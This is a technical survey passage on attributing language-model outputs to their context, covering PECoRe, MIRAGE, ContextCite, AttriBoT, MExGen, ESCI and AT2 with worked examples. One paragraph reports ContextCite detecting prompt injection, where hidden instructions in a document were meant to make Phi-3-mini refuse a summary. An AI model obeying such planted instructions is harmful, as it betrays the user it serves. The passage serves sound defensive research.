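Most words in a response don't need an explanation. In *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) introduced PECoRe, a framework that finds the output words that depend on the context, then explains only those. They built it for translation, where choosing the right pronoun may require the previous sentence.

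PECoRe runs the model over the same output twice, once with the context and once without it. The generated prefix stays in place both times. At each position, the program compares the two sets of next-token probabilities, P with the context and Q without it, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. In the bridge example, suppose "five" has a probability of 0.6 with the documents and 0.1 without them. If all other words count as a single alternative, the divergence is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.9) = 0.75. The divergence is zero if the context doesn't change the probabilities.

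Sarti and colleagues compared several measures with human annotations of context-sensitive words. KL divergence did as well as or better than measures that use only the probability of the chosen word. A measure based on the context's share of the total gradient did poorly, so a large share of the gradient is not a reliable sign that a word depends on the context.

The method can also find errors that nobody thought to look for. In one translation from English to French, a rugby score of 26-00 became "26:00". PECoRe marked the odd format as context-sensitive and traced it to the kick-off time, 10:00, in the previous sentence.

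*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to answers that a model bases on retrieved documents. Its method, MIRAGE, selects tokens whose divergence is at least one standard deviation above the average for the answer. It then uses gradients to link each selected token to words in the documents, and cites for each sentence every document linked to any of its selected tokens. Selecting tokens saves a lot of computation. MIRAGE needs two forward passes (ordinary runs of the model), plus one backward pass for each selected token. A backward pass computes gradients and takes more computation than a forward pass. If MIRAGE selects 60 tokens in a 670-token report, it needs 60 backward passes instead of 670.

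A drawback of the threshold is that whether a word passes depends on the other words. Suppose an answer consists only of sentence 2, in which "$2" has a divergence of 2.0, "five" has 0.75 and each of the other ten words has 0.1. The threshold is then 0.85, and "five" falls below it. Adding twenty more words with a divergence of 0.1 would lower the threshold to 0.53, and "five" would pass.

Qi and colleagues tested MIRAGE on long answers to questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, comparing its citations with those that two small models had written into their own answers. On a measure that combines precision and recall, MIRAGE scored 45.6 against Zephyr's 30.6, and 27.6 against Llama 2's 26.0. A natural language inference model scored the citations by whether the documents support the answer, not whether they influenced it. Both MIRAGE and the models' own citations did worse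 on short sentences, perhaps partly because the test gives a sentence without citations a score of zero.

Researchers have since reused the comparison for other purposes. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) removes one context sentence at a time and measures the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that never exceeds log 2. It ranks the context sentences but doesn't select output tokens. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) uses PECoRe to keep only the context sentences that contain the most influential tokens. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) makes the comparison as the model writes, and treats a step as neutral if the context barely changes the prediction.

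*Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shortens the context to its most recent part instead of removing the documents. In human-written texts, 75% to 80% of a model's correct and confident next-word predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens. To find the exceptions, the paper compares the prediction from the last 32 tokens with the prediction from the full text. In a long report, this test could flag a word that depends on something the model wrote several pages earlier. PECoRe would tend to miss such a word because it leaves the generated prefix in place. As a small example, the "One" in sentence 3 of the bridge summary remains easy to predict without the documents because "six" and "five" are already in the summary.

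Jiang and colleagues look for cases where deleting one earlier word changes the model's most probable next word. Many of these cases are trivial. In one example, the most probable word is "complete", at 14.4%. Deleting an earlier "and" lowers this to 8.5%, and "significant" becomes the most probable word, at 12.1%. Jiang and colleagues also asked people to review 150 influential words that the model had classified as irrelevant, and the reviewers agreed that 87% were superfluous to the reasoning. Selecting words by their sensitivity to context will therefore include some that are not worth a reader's time.

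### Dividing the text after scoring

Software can sometimes choose the segments after it computes the scores. With ablation, a single run of the model gives the log probability of every token in the response, and software can save these values and group them into segments later. Log probabilities add up over tokens, so removing a source changes a segment's log probability by the sum of the changes for its tokens. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) explains the summed log probability of the whole output.

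For sentence 2 of the bridge summary, the drops in log probability might look like this:

| Part of sentence 2 | Budget sentence deleted | Price sentence deleted |
|---|---|---|
| "This year's budget of $2 million" | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| "will pay for" | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| "five new beams" | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Whole sentence | 5.6 | 2.0 |

If someone later wants to treat "will pay for five new beams" as one segment, they can add the existing scores, 0.1 + 1.5 = 1.6 and 0.2 + 1.8 = 2.0, without running the model again.

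This works for any method that is linear in the target, meaning that the score for the sum of two targets is the sum of their scores. Integrated Gradients is linear if it explains log probabilities and uses the same baseline and steps throughout. But gradient methods need a backward pass for each token to score tokens separately, and only one to score a whole sentence. Waiting to choose the segments therefore adds much more computation with gradients than with ablation, where it adds almost none.

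Wei and colleagues define a segment's score as a sum, but their program divides that sum by the number of tokens. To combine such averages correctly, software has to weight each one by the length of its part. In the table, the three parts of the budget sentence average 0.67, 0.03 and 0.50 per word. The plain average of these is 0.40, but the correct average for the whole sentence is 5.6 / 12 = 0.47.

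In other calculations, the scores for individual words don't sum to the score for the whole segment. Probability is the simplest example. With the price sentence in the input, the probability of "five new" is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Without it, the probability is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, a drop of 0.25. If software scores the words separately, the probability of "five" drops by 0.5 and that of "new" by 0, for a total of 0.5.

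Wang and colleagues use two measures that aren't linear. They start from the Integrated Gradients scores a₁, …, a_N of the N tokens in a segment and compute:

strength = Σ|aₙ| / √N

consistency = |Σaₙ| / Σ|aₙ|

Suppose one segment has token scores of 3 and 1, and the next has −3 and −1. Each has a strength of 2.8 and a consistency of 1. Merging them gives a segment with a strength of 4 and a consistency of 0. Wang and colleagues count a segment as important only if it is strong and its consistency is at most 0.8. The separate segments would fail this test, but the merged one could pass, even though the token scores are the same.

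Yes-or-no rules have the same problem. *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (2025) credits a document with a statement if the document contributes strongly to a large enough share of the statement's tokens. Suppose the required share is half, and a document contributes strongly to two of the three tokens in one segment and one of the five in the next. It would get credit for the first segment, but if the two segments were merged, it would get none, because it contributes strongly to only three of the eight tokens.

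When the segments change, how much has to be recomputed depends on where the nonlinear step comes. Software that has saved the token scores with their signs can recompute strength and consistency without running the model. Ding and colleagues keep only the two highest-scoring document tokens for each output token. This step is nonlinear, but it happens before tokens are combined, so they can reuse the results for any span. Integrated Gradients for the probability of a whole phrase requires running the model again for each new phrase, because the probability changes along the path from the baseline.

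### Large and small segments

These sums are easy to compute, which is a good reason to score small units and group them afterward. With ablation, small input segments take more computation because each one may need its own deletion, so some methods start with large sources and split only the important ones. Small output segments require no extra deletions unless they also serve as sources.

Output segments serve as sources in the study by Wei and colleagues, which measures how each step affects later ones. Their method needs about one run of the model per segment, but their test of the scores needs many more. For every output segment, the test removes up to 20% of the earlier segments, one after another. With 10 prompt segments and 100 output segments, the method needs about 110 runs and the test about 1,200. With 200 output segments, the test would need about 4,400, which is the main reason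 they limit the output to 100 segments.

Large segments are quicker to read but can hide where a particular claim came from. In the table for sentence 2, the budget sentence has by far the highest score for the whole sentence, mostly because it supplied "$2 million". For "five new beams", the price sentence scores slightly higher than the budget sentence. A reader checking the number of beams who saw only the top source for the whole sentence would miss the price.

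Explaining a single token is also not a safe substitute for explaining a long passage. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) found that attribution to the prompt is strongest for the first one or two generated tokens and then declines smoothly, while later tokens depend more on what the model has already written. The prompt still has a measurable effect throughout, which is a reason to combine scores over the whole passage. Some methods that score internal features average over an entire conversation turn.

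Small segments can also be hard to understand on their own. "One of the six will therefore have to wait" means little without the earlier sentences. This is a problem for readers and for programs that look for supporting evidence, but not for fixed-response scoring, which keeps the earlier sentences in the input. Decontextualization would rewrite the sentence as something like "One of the six rusty beams on the Mill Street Bridge will have to wait." That version is better for finding support, but the original words are still the right ones for measuring influence because the model wrote them.

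Attribution should also cover pronouns, even though they carry little meaning alone. In another translation that Sarti and colleagues examined, the model used the feminine "elles" for a king and a woman traveling together, where French requires the masculine "ils". PECoRe traced the error to the phrase "mob of market women" in the previous sentence.

Claims spread over several sentences are the hardest to divide. In the bridge summary, the point that the budget falls one beam short depends on "six" in sentence 1, "five" in sentence 2 and "One" in sentence 3. In a long report, such words could be pages apart, and a rule that produces only continuous segments can't group them without including everything in between. With additive scores, software can easily add up the results for separate words, but the words first have to be marked as a group, for example by a reader who highlights them. Grouping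 them also hides how they affect one another, such as the influence of "five" on "One".

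## Removing parts of the input and scoring the response again

The simplest ablation method is leave-one-out. Software deletes one source, scores the original target span again, puts the source back and moves on to the next one. The attribution score of source i is

scoreᵢ = log p(target | all sources) − log p(target | all sources except i)

If the target span is "five new beams" and the sources are the six sentences in the bridge documents, the results might look like this:

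| Deleted sentence | Log probability of "five new beams" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.31 | |
| "Inspectors examined the Mill Street Bridge in March." | −1.31 | 0.00 |
| "They found rust on six steel beams." | −1.41 | 0.10 |
| "The city has set aside $2 million for the bridge this year." | −2.81 | 1.50 |
| "Replacing one beam costs $400,000." | −3.10 | 1.79 |
| "During the bridge repairs, route 14 will run over Harbor Road." | −1.31 | 0.00 |
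| "It will skip two stops on Mill Street." | −1.29 | −0.02 |

The budget and the price receive nearly all the attribution. The last sentence has a slightly negative score, so the target became more probable without it, perhaps because that sentence makes the model more likely to write "two" instead of "five" as the next number.

Leave-one-out needs one run of the model for each source, plus one for the full input. That makes seven runs for the bridge documents, but several hundred for a long article.

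### Facts that appear twice

Suppose the model also received the minutes of a council meeting, which include the sentence "Each new beam will cost the city $400,000." If software deletes the price from the budget document, the model can still read it in the minutes, and if software deletes it from the minutes, the model can still read it in the budget document. Both sentences therefore get a score near zero, so the price seems not to matter. Yet deleting both would lower the log probability by 1.79, just as before. This problem is probably common, because search results about one event often repeat the same facts.

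Leave-one-out makes the opposite error when two sources are useful only together. The model needs both the budget and the price to work out "five", so deleting either one makes the word hard to predict. Deleting both might lower the log probability by only 2.1, but their separate scores add up to 3.29 because each score counts the loss of the same word.

In both cases, each score correctly measures the effect of removing one sentence. The scores mislead only when someone treats them as shares of the credit or adds them up to predict the effect of a larger deletion.

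### Random deletions and a linear fit

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, deletes many sources at once and works out afterward which ones mattered. It has six steps:

1. Split the context into d sources, normally sentences.
2. Draw n random masks. Each mask keeps or deletes every source with probability 1/2.
3. For each mask, run the model on the remaining sources and record the probability p of the original response.
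4. Convert each p to log(p / (1 − p)), the logit of the response's probability.
5. Fit a linear surrogate model that predicts this logit from the mask.
6. Read the weights of the surrogate model as attribution scores.

The linear model predicts the logit rather than the probability because its output can be any number, while a probability must be between 0 and 1. For "five new beams", p is 0.27 with all the documents and 0.045 without the price, so the logit falls from −0.99 to −3.06. This drop of 2.06 is a little larger than the drop in log probability, 1.79. For a long response the two drops are almost identical, because p is tiny and 1 − p is close to 1.

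The surrogate model has the form

predicted logit = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where vᵢ is 1 if the mask keeps source i and 0 if it deletes it. ContextCite fits the weights with LASSO, a standard method that minimizes the squared prediction errors plus a penalty, λ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). The penalty pushes most of the weights to exactly zero.

This suits the task because most statements depend on few sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the probability of a statement by a factor of at least two, and found that few sentences met this standard even in long contexts. When only k of the d sources matter, the number of masks needed grows, in theory, in proportion to k × log d. A context twice as long therefore needs only slightly more masks if the response still depends on the same number of sentences.

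In one example, Llama-3-8B used a 98-sentence context to answer a question about the weather in Antarctica, and ContextCite used 32 masks. Ordinary regression could not determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, but LASSO could because two sentences accounted for most of the effect. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues plotted the probabilities for random masks, the points formed four clusters, one for each combination of those two sentences being present or absent. The effect of removing both sentences was about the sum of the effects of removing each one, as a linear model assumes.

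ContextCite handles repeated facts better than leave-one-out, though not well. Take the two sentences that give the price of a beam, assume that nothing else changes the result, and fit the log probability directly to keep the arithmetic simple. Without the LASSO penalty, the best linear fit gives each sentence a weight of 0.90:

| Price in the budget document | Price in the minutes | Actual log probability | Linear prediction |
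|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | −1.31 | −0.86 |
| Kept | Deleted | −1.31 | −1.76 |
| Deleted | Kept | −1.31 | −1.76 |
| Deleted | Deleted | −3.10 | −2.65 |

A reader would now see that both sentences matter, because a quarter of the masks delete both. But the surrogate model wrongly predicts that deleting one of them would make the response less probable. Each additional copy also halves the weights. With m copies, each gets 1.79 / 2ᵐ⁻¹, so five copies get 0.11 each, which the penalty could reduce to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues list repeated information as a likely cause of failure. They suggest setting aside a few masks and checking whether the surrogate model predicts their results before trusting its weights.

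### How well ContextCite works

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and a measure of similarity in meaning. They tested Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about a Wikipedia article, questions that require several documents, and news articles to summarize. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat the other methods on both the log-probability drop and the linear datamodeling score, and more masks could improve its results further. Attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

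The number of runs ContextCite saves depends on the length of the context. The Wikipedia articles had 166 sentences on average, so leave-one-out needed about five times as many runs as ContextCite. The news articles averaged only 32 sentences, so the two methods needed about the same number of runs. All the examples fit in a window of 8,192 tokens, so the results don't show how many masks ContextCite would need for a context of several hundred thousand tokens.

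ContextCite can also score single words, but it needs more masks to do so and predicts the effects of deletions less well. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement may depend on many separate words, and that words depend on one another more than sentences do. In one example, a model correctly stated that the third quarter of a football game was scoreless. The highest-scoring word (14.1) was in the passage about that quarter, but the second-highest (7.09) was in a passage about a scoreless first quarter.

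Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried three uses for the scores. In the first, they gave a model only the top-scoring sources for its answer and asked whether the answer followed from them. On two question-answering datasets, the model distinguished its correct answers from its wrong ones much better this way than when it reread the whole context. This combines the two kinds of evidence, since ablation finds the text that influenced the answer and the model then judges whether that text supports it.

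They also had the model answer again using only the top-scoring sources, which made its answers more accurate, even though these same sources had led to the original answers. Removing the other sources can help if the model found the right passage but misread it because of the irrelevant text around it, but not if the model relied on the wrong passage.

The third use was detecting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time, though two of the test sets had only about 20 examples each. In one miss, the attack was meant to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarize an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and the model did refuse. But ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, and the model refused even without the attack. This counted as a failure, although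 the attribution was probably right.

### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, kept leave-one-out and looked for ways to compute it faster. Their system combines several shortcuts.

The first way to save work is to reuse earlier computation. As a model reads a text, it computes internal values for each token, called keys and values, which depend only on that token and the ones before it. If software deletes the fifth sentence of the bridge documents, the values for the first four sentences don't change, so the software can store those values and recompute only what comes after the gap. On average across all the deletions, this saves about half the work.

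Another shortcut is to search in two stages. The program first deletes each paragraph in turn and finds the ones with the highest scores. It then deletes single sentences from a shortened context that contains only those paragraphs. If the context has 100 sentences in 20 paragraphs of five, and the program keeps the top four paragraphs, ordinary leave-one-out processes 99 sentences 100 times, or 9,900 in total. The two-stage search processes 95 sentences 20 times and then 19 sentences 20 times, or 2,280 in total, about 4.3 times fewer.

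AttriBoT can also do the scoring with a smaller model from the same family, called a proxy, instead of the large model. The proxy scores the large model's response with and without each source. A more careful version uses the proxy to discard unimportant sources, then has the large model score the rest.

| Shortcut | Approximate saving | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Stored keys and values | 2 times in theory, 1.6 in practice | Almost nothing, only rounding errors |
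| Paragraphs before sentences | Up to the number of sentences per paragraph | Any important sentence in a discarded paragraph |
| Proxy model | The ratio of the model sizes, about 9 times for 8 billion parameters in place of 70 billion | Differences between the two models |
| Proxy first, then the large model | About the same as the proxy alone for long contexts, if the number of sources kept is fixed | Any important source that the proxy ranks low |

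Liu and colleagues tested the assumptions behind these shortcuts on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several Wikipedia articles. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the score of a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the summed scores of its sentences. Scores from a proxy with 8 billion parameters correlated at 0.94 with those of the large model, and scores from a proxy with 1 billion correlated at 0.88. When the 8-billion proxy chose ten sources for the large model to score, it kept 85% of the sources that stood out in the large model's own scores.

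Together, the shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, and its scores were still closer to the exact ones than those of earlier methods. Attributing a response then takes about a thirtieth of the time needed to write it, partly because a model can score an existing response in a single pass but has to write a new one token by token.

AttriBoT also did better than ContextCite for the same amount of computation, but the comparison favors AttriBoT because Liu and colleagues treated the exact leave-one-out scores as the right answer. ContextCite instead estimates the average effect of a source when about half of the others are missing. In the example with two copies of the price, the exact leave-one-out scores for both sentences would be near zero, so ContextCite would be marked down for giving them credit.

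### A guarantee on the number of runs

AttriBoT's reductions in computation were measured in experiments, and the assumptions behind them could fail for a different model or document. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, November 2026) proves that, if the model meets a certain condition, an algorithm can estimate every leave-one-out score with a number of evaluations that doesn't depend on the length of the prompt.

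The algorithm replaces deletion with a dial. Each token i has a weight wᵢ, where 0 leaves the token in place, 1 deletes it, and values in between reduce the attention that other tokens pay to it. Let φ(w) be the log probability of the response for a given setting of the dials. Deleting only token i gives a Taylor series, which builds up the value from derivatives at the original prompt:

φ(delete i) = φ(0) + Tᵢ + Tᵢᵢ + Tᵢᵢᵢ + …

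Here Tᵢ is the first derivative with respect to wᵢ, Tᵢᵢ is half the second derivative, and so on. One forward pass and one backward pass give φ(0) and the first derivatives for all the tokens.

The later terms are harder to compute. A prompt of n tokens has n² second-order coefficients Tᵢⱼ, but the algorithm uses only the n where i = j. To avoid computing them all, it draws a list of random complex numbers g₁, …, gₙ. A single calculation then gives the sum of Tᵢⱼgⱼ over all j, for every i at once. Multiplying this sum by the complex conjugate of gᵢ gives Tᵢᵢ|gᵢ|² plus terms that average to zero, so the mean over several random lists approaches Tᵢᵢ. The same lists give estimates of the higher terms. Finally, the algorithm deletes the tokens with the least certain estimates one by one to get their exact scores.

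The number of evaluations has to grow in proportion to √log(1/ε) / ε to have a 99% chance of bringing every error below a limit proportional to ε. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do better in general if its only information about the model comes from calculations of this kind.

The condition on the model is called stability. Let ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ be the size of all the coefficients of order r taken together (the square root of the sum of their squares). The model is stable if, for every positive B and every order r,

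‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ

where α(B) stays below a fixed limit however long the prompt is. In other words, the higher-order terms, which include the interactions between tokens, must shrink quickly. The proof uses the case B = 4, and its error limit is ε × α(4).

For ε = 1/16 and a 1% chance of failure, the constants in the proof add up to about 19,500 evaluations, so the method would need fewer evaluations than plain leave-one-out only for prompts of more than about 19,500 tokens. It may need far fewer evaluations in practice. Each evaluation also computes derivatives, which takes longer than an ordinary run and requires access to the model's internals. Stability also implies that no leave-one-out score can exceed α(4)/3, and an error of α(4)/16 is almost a fifth of this maximum.

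So far, the practical evidence is one small test, which Liaw and colleagues describe as a proof of concept. They gave Llama-3.2-1B twelve short news items and asked what color a heated coating turns, which only the seventh item mentions. The size of the coefficients fell over the first four orders, as stability requires. But they left the seventh item out of this measurement, keeping it in the prompt and scoring it separately by deleting it. The test therefore doesn't show whether the condition holds for the passages that matter most. The guarantee also covers leave-one-out scores even when they are misleading, as with the zeros for facts that appear twice.

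### From paragraphs down to phrases

MExGen, the method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, also starts with large sources, but its main purpose is to produce more detailed scores. It can divide the input into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. To find phrases, a program analyzes the grammar of each sentence, cuts the sentence into pieces below a maximum length and rejoins some very short pieces.

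After scoring the large units, MExGen splits only the most important. It first rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1:

rescaled score = 2 × (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest) − 1

MExGen then splits a unit if its rescaled score reaches a threshold and is among the k highest. In the leave-one-out table for the bridge documents, the price sentence has a rescaled score of 1, the budget sentence 0.68 and the sentence about rust −0.87. With k = 3 and a threshold of 0, MExGen would split the price and budget sentences and leave the rest whole. The price sentence might become "Replacing one beam" and "costs $400,000". MExGen then scores the resulting phrases and the remaining whole sentences.

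Scoring sentences first takes far fewer deletions than scoring every word. For a text of 100 sentences with 20 words each, scoring every word would take 2,000 deletions, while scoring every sentence takes 100. If MExGen then splits three sentences into words, the second round scores the other 97 sentences and the 60 words. That takes 157 more deletions, for a total of 257.

Those figures are for leave-one-out, one of three scoring methods MExGen can use. Another, C-LIME, fits a linear surrogate model, as ContextCite does, but deletes only a few units at a time so the altered text stays close to the original. It also needs more runs, typically 5 to 10 for each unit, whereas ContextCite used 32 runs for 98 sentences. The third, L-SHAP, averages the effect of deleting a unit over different combinations of deletions among its neighbors.

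C-LIME deletes only a few parts of the input at once, and L-SHAP deletes only parts that are close together, which makes both methods less able to detect repeated facts. If a price appears in more places than C-LIME can delete at once, no run removes it completely. L-SHAP has the same problem when two copies are far apart, because it never deletes both in the same run.

Because MExGen goes from large units to small ones, it can also miss evidence inside a low-scoring paragraph. If two paragraphs state the price of a beam, both may get low scores, and MExGen would split neither. A paragraph might also contain one sentence that makes the response more probable and another that makes it less probable, so that their effects cancel out. The correlation of 0.97 that Liu and colleagues found between paragraphs and their sentences suggests that such cancellation is rare, at least in HotpotQA. It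 is weaker evidence about facts repeated in different paragraphs, because the sentences that state them get low scores too. Users can choose which units MExGen splits, but they would need some reason to suspect a paragraph with a low score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues started from sentences in their main experiments, so the results don't show how often a search that starts from paragraphs would miss evidence.

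### When the service returns only text

When the model's probabilities aren't available, MExGen compares new responses with the original one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried five measures of similarity. One compares numerical representations of the whole texts, and another, BERTScore, compares representations of individual words. Two use another language model to estimate how probable the original response is, given the new one. The fifth uses a natural language inference model to estimate whether one response entails the other.

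The similarity measures agreed with one another much better than with log probability. On one summarization dataset, their rank correlations with one another ranged from 0.68 to 0.95, while their correlations with log probability ranged from 0.43 to 0.58. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using log probabilities where they are available, and found that BERTScore was the closest substitute.

They tested MExGen with deletion curves that stop at 20% of the tokens. These curves plot the fall in the response's score, so here a larger area is better. The main comparison was with PartitionSHAP, a method from a popular software library that chooses its own spans of tokens. The table shows four of the eight combinations of dataset and model:

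| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short news summaries, DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| Longer news summaries, Llama-3-8B | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| Longer news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Questions about a paragraph, Llama-3-8B | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

All three versions of MExGen beat PartitionSHAP in every combination in the table except the one with Flan-UL2. The three differed little, and plain leave-one-out was never much worse than the others. The choice of units may therefore matter more than the choice of scoring method, at least for single articles and paragraphs, which probably repeat fewer facts than a set of search results.

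Asking a model to rank the parts of its own input worked less well than MExGen. With an 8-billion-parameter Granite model on the short summaries, the model's own ranking scored 9.5 and MExGen about 19. With DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, on the longer summaries, the model's ranking scored 13.5 and MExGen 13.5 to 14.1, a much smaller gap that newer models might close.

People's judgments of the explanations differed from the results of the automatic test. In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, 57% thought the version with BERTScore better explained how the model had written a summary, and 35% chose the version with log probability. They were judging how convincing the explanations looked, not how faithful they were. In an earlier version of the paper, Monteiro Paes and colleagues also reported no significant preference between scores for whole sentences and the more detailed mixture.

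### Attribution without deletion

All the methods so far run the model again for each new response. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, from August 2026, describes ESCI, which does most of this work in advance. It is meant for closed models that return only text.

ESCI starts with a collection of prompts and the model's responses to them. It trains a network to give each pair a number called an energy, which is low when the prompt and response fit together. Some training examples pair a prompt with a response from a person or another model, so the network learns the style of the model being explained. Others pair part of a prompt with part of an unrelated response, so the network learns which sentences belong together.

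A second network then learns to select prompt sentences. Its training favors small selections where the selected sentences have a low energy with the target sentence and the remaining ones have a high energy. Once trained, it explains a response in a single pass, without querying the original model. The whole system has 181 million parameters and must be retrained for each model it explains.

The surrogate learned more than style. In 500 test cases written by another language model, it distinguished the true source of a sentence from a distractor on the same topic 95.4% of the time, compared with 57.2% for a version that had learned only to recognize the model's style.

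But matching a sentence to its likely source doesn't show that the source influenced it. In the "Berlin" example, ESCI would probably credit the document even if the model had answered from memory, because the document and the answer match so well. The paper describes the method as observational rather than causal. An optional stage of training sends shortened prompts to the original model, but ESCI deletes nothing from the prompt when it explains a particular response.

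The paper also compared ESCI with leave-one-out on short biographies that Llama-3.1-8B had written from lists of facts. ESCI's top choice had one of the two highest leave-one-out scores 58% of the time, compared with 76% for a linear surrogate model fitted to ablations. But simple string matching reached 100% on this measure, so the comparison may not be very informative about harder cases.

Researchers proposed prompt-counterfactual explanations in January 2026. This method changes the prompt to explain a property of the output, such as negative sentiment, rather than its exact words. The model writes new text for each altered prompt, and the explanation identifies what in the original prompt gave the output that property. Suppose a classifier rates the bridge summary as negative, but rates new summaries as neutral once the sentence about rust is removed. That sentence then explains the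 negative tone, even if the new summaries share hardly any wording with the original.

This is more useful than fixed-response scoring for someone who wants to change how a system behaves, because it shows what the system would write instead. It is less useful for tracing a particular claim. A new summary might not mention the number of beams at all, and its tone would not be evidence of where "five" came from. Because of sampling, the tone can also vary between two responses to the same prompt. One changed response is therefore weak evidence, and a reliable explanation needs several responses to each version of the prompt.

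## Reading influence from attention and gradients

Ablation works from outside the model, but people who have the model's weights can also use its attention weights and gradients to estimate a source's influence. The model computes attention weights on every run, while gradients take one or more backward passes. Neither directly measures what happens when a source is missing, so researchers still need ablation to check the results.

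### What an attention weight measures

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token i, a head gives every token j up to and including i a weight aᵢⱼ. The weights add up to 1, and the head uses them to compute a mixture:

output = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

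Here vⱼ is token j's value vector, a list of numbers that the head derives from that token. When the model is about to write "five" in the bridge summary, one head might give "$400,000" a weight of 0.4 and spread the remaining 0.6 over other tokens.

A token with a large attention weight can still contribute little to the head's output. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds 0.09, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 10 adds 1. The head's output may also have little effect on later layers. After several layers, the numbers at each position may carry information from other words as well as its own, so those at a full stop may carry information from the whole sentence before it. Many heads also give much of their weight to tokens with no useful content, such as punctuation or the marker that opens the input. Ding and colleagues filter out these "attention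 sinks" because they make the evidence noisy.

Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that attention weights agreed poorly with gradients, and that they could often change the weights substantially without changing the output much. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite this work as a reason for caution.

*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (Basu, Morariu and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case in which a model attended to text that did not influence its answer. Basu and colleagues took short texts containing the answer to a question and replaced the answer with a dash, so that one text read that Beats Music "was acquired by —" in 2014. The model then had to answer from memory. An attention head that normally gives most of its weight to the answer still gave a high weight to the dash, which could not have supplied the name "Apple". When Basu and colleagues multiplied the strongest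 attention values in three layers by ten, the model switched to the replaced text for 92% of the questions, so its original attention had been in the right place but too weak to affect the answer.

### Learning which heads to trust

A common way to turn attention into attribution scores is to average the weights over all heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, many of which do things unrelated to finding evidence. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a model that listed a football player's three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head gave high weights to exactly those numbers in the match report, while two others favored seemingly unrelated words.

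Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient θₕ for each head h. The score of a source s is

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ Aₕ(s)

where Aₕ(s) is the total weight that head h gives to the tokens of s, averaged over the tokens of the target span. Suppose a model has only two heads, with coefficients of 3 and 0.1, and the target is "five new beams":

| Source | Head 1 | Head 2 | Plain average | AT2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
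| Price sentence | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 1.21 |
| Budget sentence | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| Bus notice | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The plain average ranks the bus notice first. AT2 ranks it last because it has learned to discount the second head.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples and ablated 32 random sets of tokens in each. They adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlated as strongly as possible with the measured probabilities of the response (after the same logit transformation that ContextCite uses). Correlation ignores scale, so an AT2 score of 1.21 doesn't predict a drop of 1.21 in log probability. The scores are useful for comparing sources for one target span, but may not be comparable between spans.

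Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using news summaries and three sets of questions, with 400 examples from each dataset. They compared it with ContextCite-style surrogate models fitted to 32 to 256 ablations per example. On both the log-probability drop and the linear datamodeling score, AT2 did about as well as surrogates that used many ablations. It also consistently beat averaged attention and a gradient method. Its lead over averaged attention was especially large on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging worked poorly.

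AT2 did about as well with coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions as with coefficients learned from the task itself. Coefficients learned with single tokens as sources also worked for scoring whole sentences. However, the responses had at most 512 tokens and the longest articles had about 20,000 characters, so the tests provide little evidence about very long prompts or reports.

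Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes. After that, each explanation takes less than half the time of one forward pass and about an eighth of the time of a backward pass. ContextCite needs at least 32 forward passes per response, so AT2 uses less computation overall after about 2,000 responses. The comparison counts responses rather than sentences because ContextCite can reuse the same 32 passes for every sentence in a response.

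These times include recomputing the attention weights, since fast software usually doesn't store them. For a 670-token response to a 10,000-token prompt, the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B produce about 6.9 billion weights, which take up nearly 14 gigabytes at two bytes each.

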